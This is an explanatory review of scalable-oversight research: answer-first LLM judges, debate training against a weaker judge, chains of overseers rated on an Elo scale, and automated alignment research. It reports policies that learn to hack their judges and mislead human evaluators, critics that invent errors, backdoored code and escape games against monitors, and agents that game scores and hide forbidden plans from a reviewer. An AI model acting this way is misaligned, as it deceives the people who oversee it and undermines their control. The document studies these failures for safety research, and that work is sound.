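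Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before using the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. It now accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, although the policy's answer was still visible. A judge that really answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy.

This judge solved 93 percent of the problems, which limits the share to 7 percent. When Zhou used a stricter version as the reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

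The formula also implies that the method gives little protection to a judge that cannot solve the problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found this on programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run in rounds of eight, and a search kept the two best-scoring programs to seed the next round. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel used hidden tests to count programs that scored at least 0.8 but were wrong.

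| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge answers first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the second task, the judge's own program was wrong. In one run, the surviving programs passed the same share of hidden tests as the judge's.

Gozel proposes testing the judge by having it solve the tasks several times and scoring its solutions with hidden tests, which costs pennies. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once in three attempts and never solved the duration task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 wrong programs out of 96. The method's perfect result on the interval task may be partly luck, because it depended on a single solution that happened to be correct, and Opus solved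 the task in only one of three attempts. Three attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate well.

The method suits a judge that could solve the problem but reads carelessly. Gozel found that none of 24 default judge set-ups in popular evaluation software uses it. But an overseer weaker than the policy may have no correct answer of its own to compare with the policy's.

### People as judges

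*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also found that training a model with an imperfect reward led people to accept more of its wrong answers and programs. In the study, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
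|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training used an automatic substitute for human judgment rather than these evaluators' verdicts, but the resulting model also persuaded people. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests than before, but still made more mistakes.

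The question-answering result has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model saw no text at all. A policy trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so training can improve little except its persuasiveness. On the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the prompts.

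Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they went back to the short texts but kept the newer policy and their other changes, the reward hacking was still absent, but accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with people or retest the other two rewards.

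The original author who was contacted described the missing text as part of the design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either. An overseer without the evidence is a realistic case for scalable oversight. But with this design, the experiment shows what happens when both the overseer and the policy lack the evidence, and it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

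### Google DeepMind's debate training

An opponent could help where an answer-first judge cannot, by pointing out flaws that a judge may be able to confirm even in a solution it could not have produced. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debaters trained against each other. But the debaters defended assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

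In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested training a stronger model against a weaker judge. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers. The judge solved 66.7 percent of the test problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

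One policy plays both roles, under different prompts:

1. Alice, the generator, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favour. Bob's is 1 − r.

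If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25, minus any penalties for breaking the word limit or the required format. The rewards contain no information about the correct answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that a developer would deploy only Alice's first answer.

The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same policy. One is ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge sees only Alice's solution. The other, used as an approximate ceiling, gives Alice a reward of 1 if her final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

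| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45,

or about 45 percent of the gap. This is a stricter use of PGR than in weak-to-strong experiments, because the starting point is a policy trained by the judge, whereas the usual one is the weak model's own accuracy. Measured from the judge's 66.7 percent, training with the judge alone already recovers a little over half of the gap, and debate recovers about three quarters.

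The 45 percent is also rather uncertain, because it comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and only one with correct answers. If the ceiling were one point higher, the figure would be 37 percent. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because several attempts at the same problem are not independent.

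### Why holding the peak matters more

With the judge alone, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and stayed there for many more steps. The researchers consider this stability more important than the two-point gain.

A developer would get the 72.6 percent in the table only by stopping training at the right moment, and finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers, as it did in OpenAI's experiment. Without them, the developer would see only the rising reward and might keep training well past the peak. The exact stopping point matters much less when accuracy holds steady.

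To see what went wrong, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. Their measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FP count the correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, while TN and FN count the wrong and correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of them along with 10 of the 25 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.58. If training then leads it to accept 20 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.19, even though 75 percent of its verdicts are still right.

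Under RLAIF, the judge's MCC fell steadily. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained remarks that imitated the judge or the absent Bob, and the judge's written evaluations had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice did not start adding such remarks, although she still took unjustified shortcuts.

Slower training could account for part of the difference. The researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter for stability, and only half of each batch trained Alice. Judge hacking would probably have taken longer under those conditions even without Bob. Slower training does not explain the higher peak as easily.

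Rewards on training problems and new problems stayed much closer together when they came from a judge than when they were based on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, a policy that learns to exploit the judge on a few problems could go on to exploit it on all of them, which may be why hacking is so hard to contain.

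### A weaker judge and misleading prompts

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. MCC held up worst with the judge alone, better with Bob, and best when Alice could also reply to Bob's critique. With her reply, accuracy was nearly as high as the normal judge's had been with a single critique.

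The extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals added nothing when the models were fixed. Longer debates may therefore help mainly when the judge is weak, which is the case that matters for oversight. But the arguments were poor. Bob often made false claims about what Alice had written, and Alice's replies became more emphatic and accusatory. The researchers call the improvement only a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

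In another experiment, Alice was prompted to give a wrong answer and make it convincing. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak, both with and without Bob. Kenton and colleagues suggest that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was the easier way to earn reward. As before, accuracy stayed high for longer with debate.

Bob responded differently when prompted to mislead. Under the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge became less reliable, but Alice's accuracy still rose about as much as with an ordinary Bob. The researchers regard these prompts as a mild test, because an instruction is easier to unlearn than a tendency learned in earlier training.

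### What failed, and the need for limits

Several alternatives did no better than the judge alone:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The policy exploited the judge sooner, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness.
- **Short numbered steps.** Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.
- **Allowing draws in the debate.** Results were similar to the judge alone, or worse.
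- **A critic that does not train.** Results were again similar or worse, which suggests that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

The researchers also trained Bob with correct answers, against solutions from a fixed Alice. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it. The judge may partly explain the gap here, because its verdicts may be too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

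Debate also gives a second model a reason to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. They believe that, with current models and protocols, "hacking the judge is the default outcome from training with debate" unless something restricts the players.

Limits of up to 150 words worked, but a subtle error may take longer to explain, and a judge who never hears the full explanation may accept the solution. Even within the limits, Bob learned to object to correct solutions, whether his prompt told him to confirm them or to attack them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in principle. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, and they care only whether Alice's answer is correct. They are less comfortable with his use of capital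 letters and his demands that the judge rule against her.

A developer could notice the most obvious failure without having the correct answers, because Bob would win nearly every debate. It would be harder to tell whether a particular word limit is hiding real flaws.

### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result. They also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable.

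These two findings are compatible, because the judge's mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 90 percent of correct solutions and 98 percent of wrong ones. The judge is almost useless for deciding which solutions to accept. Yet a correct solution earns an average reward of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.02, so training still favours correct solutions. When a generator exploits the judge, by contrast, wrong solutions earn high rewards and training favours them. If the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward, and the generator has nothing to learn from.

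Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to task difficulty. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the policy (Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct) could solve most of the problems before training, and the judge could already assess most solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the problems artificially harder. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, trained all of the policy's parameters, and kept critiques short. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference kept the judge reliable.

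Both experiments used mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong. Debate training is meant for work such as open-ended research, where it may be much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models on such tasks, then using a more powerful judge that played no part in training to evaluate the results in place of correct answers. This would test the method on tasks without clear answers, but only for models small enough that a more powerful judge exists.

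## Chains of overseers: each model supervises the next

Google DeepMind's debate experiment used a judge only somewhat weaker than the policy. If models keep improving, they will eventually be too capable for people to supervise directly. One plan is for people to supervise a model slightly more capable than themselves until they trust it, then have that model supervise a slightly more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and others call it bootstrapping. Amplification also works in rounds, but a person, or a model that imitates one, stays in charge of each round, whereas in bootstrapping a new model becomes the overseer at each step.

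### Handing over the research

In a more ambitious version, the trusted models also do the alignment research. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, sketch how such a programme might run:

1. People confirm that a first model, Agent 0, is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden goal.
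2. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on how to align its successor, Agent 1.
3. Together they turn the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2.

At first, agents run experiments while people choose the goals and weigh the evidence. Later, agents propose research directions and write much of the safety assessment, and people review their work much as a funder reviews its projects. Assessing Agent 1 also requires estimating whether people will be able to judge its research. Otherwise, they could trust Agent 1 and still have no sound assessment of Agent 2.

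### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels and colleagues tried to put numbers on such a chain. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. The formula is

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 percent chance of winning. If it is rated 400 points lower, its chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent.

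Each model received two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat while its general ability was too low for it to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and then level off once it played as well as the game allows, as with perfect play in noughts and crosses. A simple counting game showed all three stages.

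They then used four games meant to resemble real oversight. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final model is 400 general points above the first overseer and the chain has the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Who gains more from general ability | Success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden killer by discussion and voting | Overseer | 13.5% |
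| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots code that fails on a secret input | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The trend is most worrying in Backdoor Code, where stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. But a working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to escape detection than one from a weak model.

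All four figures come from extending the fitted lines beyond the range of the data, which assumes that neither side's skill levels off. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. The opponents were also prompted to cheat or escape, and a model that had learned such behaviour in training might act differently. The results are therefore stronger evidence that success depends heavily on the task than they are a guide to how often oversight would fail with today's models.

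### How many steps to take

Adding steps to the chain makes each step easier, but each added step is another chance to fail. If four small steps each succeed 90 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all four succeed about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). A single large step is better only if it succeeds more often than that.

Engels and colleagues derive a formula for the case where a point of general ability adds one point to both sides' ratings in the game. Let G be the total gap in general ability, n the number of steps, and A the overseer's advantage against an opponent of equal general ability. Then

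P(all steps succeed) = [1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

The table shows how this applies to an 800-point gap, first in a game that favours the overseer by 400 points and then in an even game.

| Steps | Each step, overseer favoured | All steps, overseer favoured | All steps, even game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

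When the game favours the overseer, four steps do much better than one. Eight do worse than four because even a tiny step succeeds at most 91 percent of the time here, so each extra step adds another chance of failure. In the even game, splitting the gap into steps lowers the chance of success, so a chain can't fix an oversight method that gives the overseer no advantage.

Developers would also have to repeat the process for as long as they build stronger models. If a new generation arrives every six months and each carries a 10 percent risk of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 3.3 years. By comparison, US regulators require a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year.

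### Failures that depend on each other

The 66 percent figure assumes that the four links fail independently, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may not. Dependence can raise the figure as well as lower it. If all four links rely on one method that either works at every link or fails at every link, the whole chain succeeds 90 percent of the time.

But the same dependence makes a failure harder to notice. If the second model is misaligned and its overseer misses this, the second model may approve a third that shares its faults or hidden goal. Each later assessment then looks like more evidence that the chain is sound. Even without a hidden goal, successive models may share blind spots, since models tend to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

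The 90 percent estimate may also not hold at every link. Developers can measure how often oversight succeeds at the first link, where people still know many of the right answers. They have no such measurement for the fourth link, where the work is harder to judge and the overseer is a product of the previous three links.

### What has to happen at each link

"Each model supervises the next" describes an arrangement of overseers but not their methods. The formula takes the overseer's advantage, A, as given. Catching a backdoor does not make the model that wrote it trustworthy, so a developer still has to train the stronger model and decide when to rely on it. Both tasks require a method, such as debate, critiques or weak labels, and the method's conditions have to hold at every link, each time with a more capable model.

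The plan also needs a way to detect a faulty model before it becomes an overseer. One possible test is to give the current overseer some models with deliberately planted faults and count how many of the faults it finds. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people. The test can reveal a poor overseer, but an overseer that scores well could still miss faults that nobody thought to plant.

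### Alignment tasks with a score

Some alignment work does have a usable measure of success. In August 2026, Anthropic followed up its automated search for weak-to-strong methods with *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). The study covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small open model, tried each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received scores from three to five public benchmarks.

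Each method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that achieved 90 percent on one benchmark and 40 percent on another would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and one that achieved nothing on one of them would score 0. This discouraged methods that worked on only one benchmark. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

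The agents also beat the best idea from experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these cases the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

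In one experiment that resembles a single link in the chain, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, produced a version that scored 65 percent on Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents test conversations and a model judge grades the replies. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent.

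This is evidence that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, but the two models were close in capability. They score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. Sonnet 5 also chose its data by repeatedly checking results from the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so that score probably overstates how well the improvement would carry over to other tests.

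Chen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because fixes can be tested on an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. These benchmarks are also fallible, since some use a model as judge and all are proxies for behaviour in real use. The check for lost capabilities was also coarse. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the check could only rule out drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The version titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) states the claim more narrowly and warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

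### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues discuss open-ended research of that kind. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise because people reliably recognise a good result even if they cannot define it. Others are hard to supervise because people's judgment is systematically wrong. A safety assessment depends on at least two of these hard tasks.

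Researchers can't put a very capable model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they test it in safer settings and judge how far the results carry over. They then have to combine many such results, whose errors are related. Suppose ten studies would each miss a scheming model half the time. If the misses are independent, all ten miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if the studies share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is, they all miss the model about 10 percent of the time. The combined assessment can therefore be badly overconfident even if no single study contains a mistake.

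Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in automated research, for several reasons. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the tested model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors are more alike. They also produce far more work than people can read carefully. Eventually their arguments may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

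In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, the error might be discovered only after developers have deployed a misaligned model, so Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents have to do these tasks reliably the first time. These errors can occur without sabotage, because an honest agent trained on flawed judgments could produce a convincing assessment that is wrong.

The obvious remedies have the same problem. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones, but they would need to judge the agents' work on the hard tasks to check that it did. Debate and amplification could split an assessment into smaller judgments, but some of those would still be fuzzy, such as how relevant one experiment is to a different model. Existing protocols also have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

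This is an argument about what could go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often automated research contains hidden errors, but they propose experiments that could. In one, agents would continue research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended, so that the real outcomes could serve as ground truth. In another, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, helped by agents, would try to find them.

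### Would the chain hold?

Optimists compare the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is that current models are fairly well aligned, and the inductive step is that each new model is only a little stronger than the one that helps to align it. The inductive step depends on whether the gaps between models stay small, which is hard to measure. Ratings based on pairwise comparisons have risen by fairly steady amounts, while the length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially. Neither directly measures how hard it is for one model to oversee the next.

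In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called automating alignment research "a very good plan" but gave four reasons why people still have to work on the hard problems. Much of the research will probably still need people when those problems arrive. The automated researcher must be aligned, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. People who have not worked on these problems will not know what to ask for or how to judge the answers. And in a race between developers, there may be too little time to leave everything to the end.

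Hubinger also thought that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, so developers had not yet faced the hard version of the oversight problem. If he was right, the good behaviour of models up to that point is little evidence about the later links. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, made a similar point in a June 2026 interview that Reed summarised for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Irving thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

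Paul Christiano, who helped to invent both amplification and debate, is more worried about the pace. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he argued in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that a rapid acceleration of AI research by AI would make alignment technically harder and failure more harmful. By November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during that acceleration. He wants developers to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect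 their models and research from theft, because otherwise they may be unable to stop even if they see one model failing to supervise the next.
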